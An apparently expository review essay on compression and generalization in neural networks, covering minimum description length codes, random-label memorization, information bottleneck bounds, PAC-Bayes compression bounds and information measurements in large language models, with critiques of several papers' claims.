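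Hinton and van Camp tested the method by predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each one, using a network with 521 weights and only 105 training cases. With ordinary weights and no penalty, the network's squared error on new molecules was 0.967 times that of always guessing the mean. The ratio was 0.286 with noisy weights and 0.317 with a carefully tuned L2 penalty.

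However, a network that ignored its inputs and always predicted the mean had an even shorter description than the good network. To avoid this solution, Hinton and van Camp counted only 5% of the weights' description length at the start of training and gradually raised this share to 100%. They called the useless solution a "serious embarrassment", either for MDL or for their way of describing the weights.

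### How many bits do the labels take?

Graves extended the method to most kinds of network in 2011, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*. Blier and Ollivier then compared this variational code with others on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They counted the bits needed to send all the training labels to someone who already has the images. For MNIST, the uniform code takes 60,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or 199 kilobits.

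| Code | MNIST, kilobits | MNIST, test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | CIFAR-10, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2–24.1 | 95.5–98.2% | 89.0 | 61.6–66.5% |
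| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

The variational rows have ranges because Blier and Ollivier give two sets of figures. The two-part figures come from earlier work by others and count only the weights, so the full messages, which also encode the labels, would be longer. The weights alone take more bits than the uniform code, both for an ordinary network and for one compressed for use on small devices.

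The random subspace code comes much closer. It trains only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers and converts them into all the weights with a fixed random pattern, which the receiver can recreate from a short seed. On MNIST, 290 numbers are enough for 90% accuracy, and at 32 bits each they take 9.28 kilobits. If the network is about as accurate on the training images, correcting its wrong guesses takes another 47 kilobits. The total of about 56 kilobits is well below 199 kilobits, so Blier and Ollivier's remark that two-part codes cannot compress the labels is too strong for MNIST.

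The prequential code sends no weights. On MNIST, Blier and Ollivier retrained the network each time the number of labels doubled, from 8 up to 32,768. Their best network had eight convolutional layers and encoded the labels in 4.10 kilobits, or 0.07 bits per label.

This code does well because it encodes only the information that the network could not predict from earlier labels, so a network that generalizes well at every sample size gives a short code. The code is least efficient at the start. On CIFAR-10, the best network did worse than uniform guessing for about the first 1,000 labels and needed 5,000 to make up the difference. Switching to a different model for the early labels reduced the total from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits. Using a single network and varying only its training time worked almost as well, at 34.9 kilobits.

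### Why was the variational code so long?

Training with the variational code minimizes the description length directly, so it is surprising that the result was five or six times the prequential length on MNIST and about twice on CIFAR-10. Its length can be written as

variational length = Bayesian mixture length + D(q‖posterior)

where the posterior is the exact distribution over the weights given the labels. One possible explanation is that training did not find the best q. Another is that no available q was close to the posterior, because each weight had its own independent noise.

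Independent noise can waste bits. Suppose only the sum of two weights matters, and it needs a standard deviation of 0.01. Both weights have mean 0, and π is as before. With independent noise, each weight needs a standard deviation of 0.007, and the two together take 12.8 bits. If the errors could cancel, so that one weight is too high whenever the other is too low, they would take 6.4 bits. Hinton and van Camp had already noted that their cost function overestimates the information in such weights.

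The Bayesian mixture's own code may also be longer than the prequential code, perhaps because large models predict badly at first. Blier and Ollivier doubted that the choice of π was to blame, since several alternatives gave similar results, but they left the question open. The variational code was a poor guide for choosing a network. It was shortest for small networks, and the one it selected for CIFAR-10 had less than 70% accuracy.

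The prequential results make Hinton and van Camp's second explanation more plausible, at least for image classifiers. A network's description can be long because the method of describing it is poor, rather than because the network is complicated.

### Can a network compress random labels?

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, which left no pattern linking images to labels. They trained standard networks on this data without changing the settings. The table shows results without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or an L2 penalty.

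| Network | Weights, millions | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three layers, fully connected | 1.74 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. We therefore cannot use training accuracy to tell learning from memorization.

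Blier and Ollivier prove by a counting argument that no code, including one based on a neural network, is likely to compress random labels by much. Fewer than 2^m computer programs are shorter than m bits, and each can print only one list of labels for a given set of images. The chance that any program shortens a random list by more than 21 bits is therefore less than one in a million. A random list of labels for CIFAR-10 takes about 166,000 bits uncompressed.

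A network can still memorize the labels, but as with the random labels for 4,096 inputs, this doesn't shorten the message. For example, Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer network that can fit any labels for n inputs with d features each, but it uses 2n + d weights, more than two per label.

Memorizing random labels doesn't shorten a prequential code on average, and it can lengthen it. The labels in the next block are unrelated to the earlier ones, so the best strategy on average is to guess uniformly, which uses 3.32 bits per label when there are ten classes. An overconfident network that gives one class a probability of 91% and each of the other nine 1% uses an average of 6.0 bits per label.

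Blier and Ollivier also tried the variational code on MNIST with random labels. Ordinary training can fit such labels with the same network, but when training minimized the variational code length, that length settled at the length for uniform guessing and the information in the weights fell to zero. With the true labels, the code length was below the uniform length, and about half of it was information in the weights.

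This explains why memorizing random labels does not count as learning under MDL, but not why the same training procedure learns something general from the true labels. The experiment rules out one proposed explanation, discussed by Sterkenburg and colleagues, that training can reach only a small and simple subset of the networks that the weights allow. A subset that simple could not fit random labels. The prequential code length does not explain the generalization either, because the code is short only if the network already predicts new labels well.

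### From colour to shape

MDL makes a more specific prediction about which features a network will learn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, start from the common observation that networks prefer simple features, even unreliable ones. For example, a network that has to distinguish water birds from land birds may rely on whether the background contains water. They treat the choice of feature as a two-part code. A model p that uses a particular feature costs

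L(p) + N ℓ(p)

where L(p) is the length of the model, N is the number of training labels and ℓ(p) is the average number of bits per label. On a plot against N, each model is a straight line. A simple feature starts lower, but a more predictive one has a gentler slope. The lines for models 1 and 2 cross at

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

This is the same kind of threshold as the one between two and four cells in the medical example, except that each model's length stays fixed as N grows.

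Marty and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network to classify coloured images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was 5 or higher. In the first experiment, shape always indicated the correct label, and colour did so for 75% of the images. Colour alone therefore leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty per label, while a perfect model of the shapes leaves none. If describing the shapes took 1,000 bits more than describing the colours, the switch from colour to shape would come at about 1,230 labels. If colour were right 90% of the time, the switch would come at about 2,130, because using shape would save fewer bits per label.

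In the second experiment, more data became a disadvantage. Shape predicted the label correctly for only 85% of the images. Colour alone was useless because its relation to the label was opposite in two equally common groups of images. But the last column of pixels contained one of 100 patterns, 50 for each group, which revealed the image's group. A model that memorized which group each pattern indicated could combine this with the colour to predict every label. It would fail on images with unfamiliar patterns, whereas a model based on shape would still work.

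To estimate L(p), Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and computed the prequential regret. They also included partly trained models, since a network might learn only the rough shapes of the digits. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units. To find out which feature a network used, the researchers shuffled each feature among the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

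The networks switched features at close to the predicted sample sizes. Across tasks that varied in noise and number of patterns, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. More patterns delayed the switch away from shape, as predicted. In the second experiment, reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate sample size. Beyond that point, more data from the same source made the network less reliant on shape and less robust. The main discrepancy was that the networks changed gradually, while the theory predicts a jump. Marty and colleagues attribute this to their candidate models, which each use a separate set of features, whereas a real network can combine features.

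These results are good evidence that learning curves for separate features can predict what happens when the features compete, but weaker evidence for MDL in particular. A network might rely on whichever feature gives better predictions after N labels, without adding up the earlier losses. In the medical example, that rule switches to four cells at about 30 labels instead of 156. Like MDL, it would predict a move from simple to complex features, and most changes to the task would shift its thresholds in the same direction as MDL's. Marty and colleagues do not compare the two rules.

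### Does training minimize a description length?

A network can compress its training labels well even if training does not minimize a description length. Ordinary training minimizes only the bits needed to encode the labels given the network, not the bits needed to encode the network itself. An L2 penalty adds a crude measure of the network's length, but it had little effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Without data augmentation, the small Inception network reached 86.0% test accuracy with the penalty and 85.8% without it.

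Training on random labels provides more direct evidence against the idea. When labels are random, no description of them is shorter than the one guessing gives. Memorizing them can at best match that length under an ideal code, and it gives a longer description under the variational code. Ordinary training memorizes the labels anyway, so it doesn't trade fit for simplicity as MDL does.

A weaker hypothesis is that training tends to find simple networks among those that fit the training data perfectly. This is compatible with the random-label experiment, because every network that fits random labels is complex. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise the familiar objection that simplicity depends on the choice of description language, and they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of a single model to good predictions on new data. Calling the preference for simple networks Occam's razor can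 therefore hide a substantial assumption about which models suit the data.

The prequential code makes the choice of language explicit by using the training algorithm as the language. A feature counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples, so the claim that networks prefer simple features is close to the claim that they prefer features they learn quickly. MDL also predicts how much data is needed before the network replaces a simple feature with a better one that it learns more slowly.

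Brandao, Duffner and colleagues (2023), in *Is My Neural Net Driven by the MDL Principle?*, looked for signs of MDL inside trained networks. They studied the singular values of the network's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. These values measure how strongly the network responds to input changes in different directions. From a version of MDL that separates signal from noise, they derived, under certain assumptions, that the values should follow a power law or a lognormal distribution. The singular values of networks trained on several data sets with different types of noise matched this prediction, which Brandao and colleagues take to suggest that gradient descent on noisy data implicitly follows MDL.

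The agreement is only indirect evidence, because other processes can produce the same distributions. The Jacobian of a deep network is a product of matrices, one or more for each layer, and products of many random numbers tend towards a lognormal distribution. Depth alone might account for part of the pattern. A stronger test would use a case where MDL and a rival account of training predict different distributions.

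## Does more compression mean better generalisation?

A model generalises well if its generalisation gap is small, meaning that it does almost as well on new data as on its training data. Both principles suggest that compression should keep this gap small, but the bottleneck compresses the representation, while MDL compresses the description of the model. Researchers have tried to turn each idea into a bound, an upper limit on the gap that holds with high probability, and have then tested whether more compressed networks have smaller gaps.

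### From codewords to 2^I(X;T)

The bottleneck needs the joint distribution of X and Y, which in practice someone has to estimate from a sample. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, calculated how far off the resulting values can be. For an encoder chosen before seeing the sample, with K codewords and n examples, they proved that the estimate of I(T;Y) is wrong by at most about

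(3K + 2) ln n √(ln(4/δ)) / √(2n) nats

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the coarse medical code, K is 2, and a million patients guarantee an error below 0.24 bits at 95% confidence. The typical error would be below 0.001 bits, so the bound is very loose. But it doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, only on the number of codewords.

When the same sample also determines the encoder, the main term instead grows with √(K|X|/n), where |X| is the number of possible inputs, so the sample has to be larger than |X|. That is feasible if the inputs are the words of a vocabulary, but not if they are images in CIFAR-10's format, which allows 2^24,576 different images.

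Shamir and colleagues also derived a version of the bound in terms of I(X;T), to justify penalizing I(X;T). Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, point out that the bound's constants are at least as large as |X|, so a useful guarantee needs more than |X|² examples. For the 4,096 strings of twelve binary digits, that is about 17 million examples. By then, the learner has seen every string thousands of times, so there are no new strings to generalize to.

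Tishby and Zaslavsky took a bound that grows with the number of codewords, K, but not with |X|, and replaced K with 2^I(X;T), which they called the effective size of the representation. The two quantities are equal when a deterministic encoder uses all K codewords equally often. Tishby and Zaslavsky did not prove that the replacement is valid in other cases, although their claim that compression is necessary for generalisation depends on it.

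Counting decoders shows why the step is attractive. With K codewords and a yes-or-no label, there are only 2^K ways to assign labels to codewords. A standard result limits the gap for a choice among M functions to about √(ln M / 2n), so the gap here depends on K/n. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that

gap ≤ √( (2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

If this were true, removing one bit from the representation would help almost as much as doubling the training set. In the 2017 task, with 3,482 training examples and 95% confidence, the formula limits the gap in the error rate to 0.77 for a layer that keeps all 12 bits about the input, and to 0.10 for a layer that keeps 6 bits.

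However, a code can use few bits on average and still have many codewords. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues consider a variable that takes one value 99% of the time and is otherwise spread evenly over many rare values. It can have about 2⁹² rare values with an entropy of only 1 bit. If the labels of the rare values follow no pattern, guessing them gives an overall error of 0.5%, and halving that error takes more than 2⁹¹ examples.

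They did prove that lower entropy reduces the number of examples needed, as long as the representation doesn't depend on the training data. Their bound requires about 2^(6H/ε)/ε² examples, where H is the entropy of the representation and ε is the largest acceptable gap. For H = 1 bit and ε = 0.1, this is about 10²⁰. The rare-value example shows that no proof can remove ε from the exponent.

### An encoder that memorizes its training set

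Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues also found a more serious problem, which arises when the encoder learns from the training data. Suppose an encoder outputs the correct label for every training input. On a balanced training set with two classes, T then contains 1 bit of information about the input and 1 bit about the label, which is the best possible result for the bottleneck. Yet the encoder may have only memorised the training examples.

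For example, suppose the label of a twelve-digit binary string is its first digit, and the training set has 100 different strings, 50 with each label. The encoder outputs 1 for the 50 training strings labelled 1 and 0 for everything else. It makes no training errors but gets 49% of all strings wrong. Over all 4,096 strings, I(X;T) is only 0.095 bits, because the output is almost always 0. The conjectured formula therefore limits the gap to 0.15, less than a third of its actual value.

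The formula fails because it counts only the decoders. There are four ways to assign labels to two codewords, but 2¹⁰⁰ ways to split the 100 training strings into two groups, and the trained encoder uses the split that matches the labels. I(X;T) measures how much information the finished encoder keeps about an input. It does not measure how freely the training data could shape the encoder.

The example shows that low I(X;T) is not enough to rule out this kind of memorization, so a valid bound has to restrict the encoder too. It doesn't show that real networks memorize in this way.

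### Adding the encoder's dependence on the data

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound that includes such a restriction. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is

gap ≲ √( [I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)] / n )

Here φ is the trained encoder and S is the training set. I(φ;S) measures how much the encoder reveals about the data used to train it. It is zero if training gives the same encoder for every data set, as when the encoder was trained earlier on unrelated data. The memorizing encoder reveals which 50 strings had the label 1, and specifying them takes about 335 bits. With only 100 examples, the bound then allows any gap, as it should.

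The other term, I(X;T|Y), equals I(X;T) − I(T;Y), which is the information about the input that is irrelevant to the label. It improves on I(X;T), which cannot fall to zero without losing the relevant information too. For the coarse medical code, it is 1 − 0.278 = 0.722 bits. This quantity also appears directly in the formula, not as an exponent, so removing a bit helps much less than the conjecture suggested.

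The constants depend on the distribution and can be large. In the example with 2⁹² rare values, a learner that memorises a billion examples still has a gap of 0.5%, more than a hundred times what the formula gives without the constants.

The bound applies to every layer, so one can use the layer that gives the lowest value. Later layers usually keep less information about the input, but their encoders include more of the network's weights and so can depend more on the training data. Kawaguchi and colleagues observed this trade-off in trained networks. They describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to limit the generalisation gap, but not a necessary one.

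### Networks that discard nothing

Invertible networks provide direct evidence that compression in the hidden layers is unnecessary. In 2018, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon built i-RevNet, an image classifier whose input can be recovered from any layer before the final classification step. Each block splits the activations into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = b, b′ = a + F(b)

where F is an ordinary small network. To undo the block, one sets b = a′ and a = b′ − F(a′). F itself can be any function, so the network can still learn complicated features. On ImageNet, i-RevNet was about as accurate as comparable ordinary networks.

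In theory, a tanh network keeps all the information about a finite set of inputs, but recovering the input may require extremely precise activations. i-RevNet has an explicit inverse, so its good performance is hard to attribute to compression that the estimators missed. Its final step does discard information, but every classifier must do that because its output is only a class. Saxe and colleagues' linear networks also generalised without compressing.

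In *Conjugate Learning Theory*, Qi (2026) also treats lost information as only part of the explanation. The paper's bounds on the generalisation gap depend on the information lost in irreversible layers, the largest possible loss, and a generalised entropy that relates the features to the labels.

### Bounds from compressed weights

MDL suggests compressing the model instead, and this leads to a bound with a simple proof. Choose a prefix code for models before seeing the data. A model with a codeword of L bits then satisfies

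error on new data ≤ training error + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ, for all models at once. This limits the gap by the length of the model's description, and it remains valid when training chooses the model. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, guaranteeing a gap of at most 50 percentage points requires a description of about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. A gap of at most 10 points requires about 1,400 bits. A million weights at 32 bits each are far too long for either guarantee.

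PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this to models chosen at random. They replace the code length with D(Q‖P), where Q is the distribution over models after training and P is a distribution fixed in advance. By the bits-back argument, D(Q‖P) is the net code length for sending a model drawn from Q.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, looked for networks with very short descriptions. Like the random subspace code, their method trains relatively few numbers. It also rounds each to one of a few levels learned during training, and gives common levels shorter codewords. For example, 3,000 numbers with seven levels take at most about 8,600 bits, compared with 96,000 at 32 bits each.

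The table gives the highest error, in percent, that each bound allows on new images. The last column uses a P trained on part of the data.

| Data set | Guessing | Best earlier bound | Lotfi and colleagues | With P trained on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 21.7 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90 | 49.1 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 90.0 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
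| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The figures in the last column are the tightest but explain the least. If P comes from training on some of the images, it may already be a good classifier, and the other images then serve as a test set. Lotfi and colleagues show that a simple bound computed for P alone on those other images is about as tight, so they rely on the bounds with a P that doesn't depend on the data.

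These bounds are still far above the error rates of good networks, which misclassify fewer than 10% of CIFAR-10 images. How the bounds change is more informative than their values. Shuffling the pixels of the images makes the networks harder to compress and the bound worse. Starting from a network trained on other images improves the bound, as does building rotational symmetry into a network that classifies rotated digits. Actual generalisation improves and worsens in the same cases. Members of the group later obtained bounds of this kind for large language models.

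This is good evidence that tasks on which networks generalise also have solutions with short descriptions. But the guarantee covers only the network that the compression method produced. It doesn't explain why ordinary training, which isn't designed to shorten the description, also produces networks that generalise.

### Does a short description of the weights compress the representation?

Yang and colleagues connect the two kinds of compression. They consider the training inputs together, written Xⁿ, and their representations Tⁿ. Because the encoder φ has learned from those inputs, the information that Tⁿ holds about them can come by two routes:

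I(Xⁿ;Tⁿ) ≤ I(Xⁿ;Tⁿ|φ) + I(Xⁿ;φ)

The first term on the right is what the encoder passes on once it is fixed, and the second is what the encoder itself reveals about the training inputs. If θ is the vector of weights, stored with finite precision, then

I(Xⁿ;φ) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(θ) ≤ average code length of θ

An encoder cannot carry more information than its own entropy. Because the weights determine the encoder, its entropy is no greater than theirs, and the average length of any prefix code for the weights is at least their entropy. The same code length also limits Kawaguchi and colleagues' correction, I(φ;S). A short description of the weights therefore guarantees that the encoder has not memorized much of its training set.

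Yang and colleagues go further and conclude that a model with a short description is also compressive in the modern bottleneck sense. This doesn't follow, because the inequality limits only the second term. The copying encoder, T = X, takes almost no bits to describe but keeps all the information in the input.

### Does prequential regret bound the description of the weights?

The code length of a network's weights is hard to compute, so Yang and colleagues propose using the prequential regret instead, which is the number of extra bits needed to encode the labels because the network is still learning. Blier and Ollivier had argued informally that a prequential message must contain a description of the network, because the receiver ends up with the final weights. Yang and colleagues try to make this argument exact.

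Hold the training inputs fixed, and let y stand for the whole list of training labels. Let q(y|θ) be the probability that the final network gives to this list, and let r(y|θ) be the probability that the labels were y, given that training produced θ. The theorem assumes that

q(y|θ) ≥ r(y|θ)

for every list of labels. It then follows that

average regret ≥ I(θ;y) + D(p‖q_preq)

where p is the true distribution of the labels and q_preq is the one that the prequential code implies. The proof replaces q(y|θ) with the smaller r(y|θ) in the regret and takes the average. For training without randomness, I(θ;y) is the entropy of the weights, so the regret is at least as large as the average length of their best code.

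Yang and colleagues argue that the condition is plausible when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly and many different lists of labels lead to the same weights. They did not test it, because r has no known formula for deep networks. However, q(y|θ) and r(y|θ) are both probability distributions over lists of labels, so each adds up to 1, and one cannot be at least as large as the other for every list unless they are identical. A classifier normally gives some probability to every list, including lists that would have led to different weights. If training involves no randomness and the labels affect the weights at all, the condition must therefore fail for some list.

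Ten patients from the group {1,2} are enough to show the failure. If the "weights" are the observed frequency of illness and eight of the ten patients are ill, there are 45 equally likely orders, so r is 1/45, or 0.022. The coin with θ = 0.8 gives each order a probability of only 0.0067. The theorem's conclusion fails too. If the true probability of illness is 0.8, the observed frequency has an entropy of 2.34 bits, but the prequential code that starts with half a patient of each kind has an average regret of 2.09 bits.

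When the condition fails, the regret can still exceed I(θ;y) if the early predictions are bad enough. But I(θ;y) may not be the right quantity to measure. With the inputs fixed, it measures only changes in the weights caused by random changes in the labels. If each photograph has one correct label, no such changes occur and I(θ;y) is zero, no matter what the network has learned.

### A guarantee that allows every test answer to be wrong

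Yang and colleagues combine the theorem with an earlier result by Blum and Langford to get a bound on the test error. Take m training examples and n test examples, and suppose that a random split decides which are which. If the model gets b of the m + n examples wrong, the chance that all b land in the test set is

C(n,b) / C(m+n,b)

where C(n,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from n. A large number of test errors with no training errors would thus require an unlikely split. The bound for training without randomness is the largest b for which this chance is at least

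(δ/2) × 2^(−2R/δ) / C(m+n,m)

where R is the average regret. The division by C(m+n,m) is there because the proof describes the model together with the choice of training examples, and there are C(m+n,m) possible choices.

This division makes the bound useless. If every test prediction is wrong, then b = n, and the chance is 1/C(m+n,n), or equivalently 1/C(m+n,m). The threshold is this number multiplied by δ/2 and by another factor of at most 1, so it is always smaller than the chance. The largest permitted b is therefore always n, even if the regret is zero. With ten training and ten test examples, a random split puts all ten wrong answers in the test set with probability 1/184,756, and the bound never excludes an event of that probability. Training errors don't change this, because they only raise the chance at b = n.

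The bound for randomized training contains the same term and has the same problem. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and specifying which images are in the training set takes about 39,000 bits, enough to account for any number of test errors. The support for prequential regret therefore comes from experiments.

### What the regret correlates with

Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared several measures of compression with the generalization gap. Yang and colleagues later trained 540 networks with the same settings and computed the regret by encoding the labels in up to 40 blocks of growing size. They took the figures for the other measures from the earlier paper.

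In the table, Pearson correlations measure how close the relation is to a straight line, and Spearman correlations compare only the rankings. Each cell gives the correlation with the gap in loss, then the correlation with the gap in error.

| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T), average over layers | 0.21, 0.18 | 0.85, 0.74 |
| I(X;T), lowest of any layer | 0.72, 0.57 | 0.71, 0.56 |
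| Information in all the weights about the training set | 0.25, 0.08 | 0.47, 0.31 |
| Corrected bottleneck | 0.84, 0.72 | 0.84, 0.73 |
| Corrected bottleneck, several starting weights | 0.85, 0.76 | 0.86, 0.76 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.88, 0.88 |

The regret has the highest correlation in every column. Yang and colleagues compare it with the corrected bottleneck's Pearson correlations of 0.84 and 0.72, but leave out the better version in the next row, which uses several random starting points to estimate the information in the weights. The regret's advantage over that version is clear for errors but small for the ranking by loss. The bottleneck correlations also depend on noise that Kawaguchi and colleagues added only for the measurement, so these correlations reflect the geometry of the activations as well as any information lost.

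The average of I(X;T) over the layers ranks the networks by their loss gap almost as well without the correction as with it.

On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues trained 99 networks with different depths and different amounts of dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The Pearson correlations were again about 0.9 or higher. Three networks had negative regret, which could not limit any code length. These three had strong weight decay and classified less than 25% of their training images correctly.

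A simple calculation explains much of this success. The final loss that Yang and colleagues subtract is the one on the training labels, which the network has already seen. Dividing by the number of labels gives

regret per label = (average loss while learning − test loss) + (test loss − training loss)

The first bracket is Donoway and colleagues' excess description length per label, and the second is the generalization gap in loss. If a network averages 2 bits per label while learning and ends with a test loss of 1.5 bits and a training loss of 0.1, its regret is 1.9 bits per label, made up of 0.5 bits of excess description length and a generalization gap of 1.4 bits.

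The regret therefore correlates with the gap partly because it contains the gap. It can be computed without a separate test set only because each new block of labels serves as a test set before the network trains on it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a network trained on about 88% of the images predicts the labels of the last 12%. Yang and colleagues do not report the gap measured on that last block alone, which would be the natural comparison. If it predicted the generalisation gap as well as the regret does, the rest of the code length would add nothing to the prediction.

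A network can have a large regret without having learned much structure. For example, a network that memorises random labels from ten classes has a regret of at least about 3.3 bits per label, almost all of which is the generalisation gap.

### Why the correlation does not show cause

Even a measure with no such overlap could correlate with the gap without compression affecting the gap. The 540 networks differ in depth, weight decay and batch size, and any of these can change both compression and generalisation. Stronger weight decay, for example, might make the weights easier to describe and separately make the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. If only the second effect improved generalisation, the more compressed networks would still have smaller gaps.

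The number of networks also overstates the amount of evidence. Three depths, three levels of weight decay and three batch sizes make 27 combinations, and the networks within each combination differ only in their random seed (one of four) and subset of the images (one of five). Suppose that weight decay explained 92% of the variation in both the regret and the gap, with the averages for its three levels on a straight line. The overall correlation would be 0.92 even if the regret and the gap were unrelated among networks with the same weight decay.

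A better test would change compression while holding everything else fixed. Kawaguchi and colleagues did nearly the reverse, training 216 small networks on a five-class problem while holding their estimate of I(X;T) near a constant value. The networks' generalisation gaps still differed, and even the best measure, which combined information in the representation and in the weights, had a correlation of only 0.41 with the gap. In another set of 216 small networks, where they measured information with bins, adding a bottleneck penalty to the training loss made the information in the representation a worse predictor of the gap. A measure that predicts generalisation in ordinary training can become less reliable when networks are trained to reduce it.

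## What do the measurements on large language models show?

Most of the networks in these experiments were small classifiers. A large language model has billions of weights and learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) estimated I(X;T) and I(T;Y) in such models during and after pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. Their measurements only partly support their conclusion that pre-training is lossy compression, and barely support their conclusion that it brings models close to the best trade-off the information bottleneck allows.

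### Entropy from 100 directions

Dividing every unit's output into bins takes too much memory for a model with thousands of units per layer. Conklin and colleagues instead used soft entropy, a method from an earlier thesis, Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*. It works as follows for each layer:

1. Take the layer's activations for each token in a sample of text as a vector, and scale the vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
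2. Choose 100 reference directions at random.
3. Compute the cosine between the vector and each reference direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
4. Turn the 100 cosines into probabilities in proportion to exp(cosine/ε), so that closer directions get higher probabilities.
5. Average these probabilities over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result, H(T).

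Repeating step 5 with only the tokens that share a label x gives H(T|X=x). Subtracting the average of these entropies from H(T) gives I(X;T). Conklin and colleagues divide the result by log 100, so that its maximum is 1, and average it over the layers. They set ε according to the number of units, and it is about 0.0046 for a layer with 5,120 units. In such a layer, cosines with random directions are typically about 0.014 from zero. If the cosine with one reference direction is 0.014 higher than with another, the first direction gets about 21 times the probability of the second.

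Ideally, the label X would be all the text up to the current token and the label Y all the text after it, but almost every long passage occurs only once. Conklin and colleagues therefore "back off" to short sequences, taking X as the last one to four tokens, including the current one, and Y as the same number of following tokens. At the word "sat" in "the cat sat on the mat", two-token back-off makes X "cat sat" and Y "on the". T is still the activation vector at "sat", which the model computes from all the text so far. The sample was 10,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long.

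### Which models compress?

The main results come from OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers published intermediate versions from training. In the models with 7 and 32 billion weights, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both rose at first. Later, with one-token back-off, I(X;T) fell while I(T;Y) stayed about level. With three- or four-token back-off, both fell. In the 7-billion model, this second phase began as the loss started to level off. The two phases also appeared with two other text samples and with 50 reference directions instead of 100.

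The model with 1 billion weights also expanded, but then oscillated and drifted away from the supposed optimum. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress such varied data. The evidence from other model families is mixed. A SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion weights behaved much like the small OLMo2 model, but a Pythia model with 1.4 billion did compress, while one with 6.9 billion was still expanding late in training. The Pythia models saw about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model, so the larger Pythia model may have been undertrained. The small OLMo2 model would then have failed to compress because it had too much data, and the larger Pythia model because it had too little. That is possible, but testing it would require varying model size and data separately.

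Conklin's thesis also reports late compression in a Pythia model with only 410 million weights, but no overall compression in BERT, an older model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides.

### The correlation with benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 finished open-weight models from six families. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the models' average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. The first three rows use one-token back-off.

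| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| I(T;Y) | 0.08 |
| I(T;Y)/I(X;T) | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is the mutual information between T and a label that records whether raters preferred or rejected a reply. Of the two best measures, only preference information predicted instruction following, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.07 for the ratio. The raters often preferred the more correct reply, so preference information may partly reflect whether a model can recognize a correct answer, which most of the benchmarks also test.

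If the 47 models were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.52 would run from about 0.27 to 0.70. Models from the same family share data and training methods, so the real uncertainty is larger. Conklin and colleagues also computed correlations that control for the number of weights, but better training data could still raise both the ratio and the scores. The text sample did not come from the benchmarks, so the ratio captures something general about the models.

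### A line instead of the information curve

Conklin and colleagues call the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) a model's optimality, and treat the line I(X;T) = I(T;Y), where the ratio is 1, as the bound on compression. They acknowledge in a footnote that this line is generally looser than the true information curve. The difference matters a lot when the input leaves the target uncertain, as it does in next-token prediction. In the medical example, the best encoders for β = 3, 10 and 20 have ratios of 0.37, 0.28 and 0.21. The ratio falls as the optimal encoder keeps more detail, even though all three encoders lie exactly on the information curve, so it does not measure distance from the curve.

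They could not compute the true curve for the vocabularies of the largest models. For vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, they found that the curve levels off where expected, and they assumed that it is straight up to that point. Their finding does not establish that assumption, because curves of different shapes can level off at the same point.

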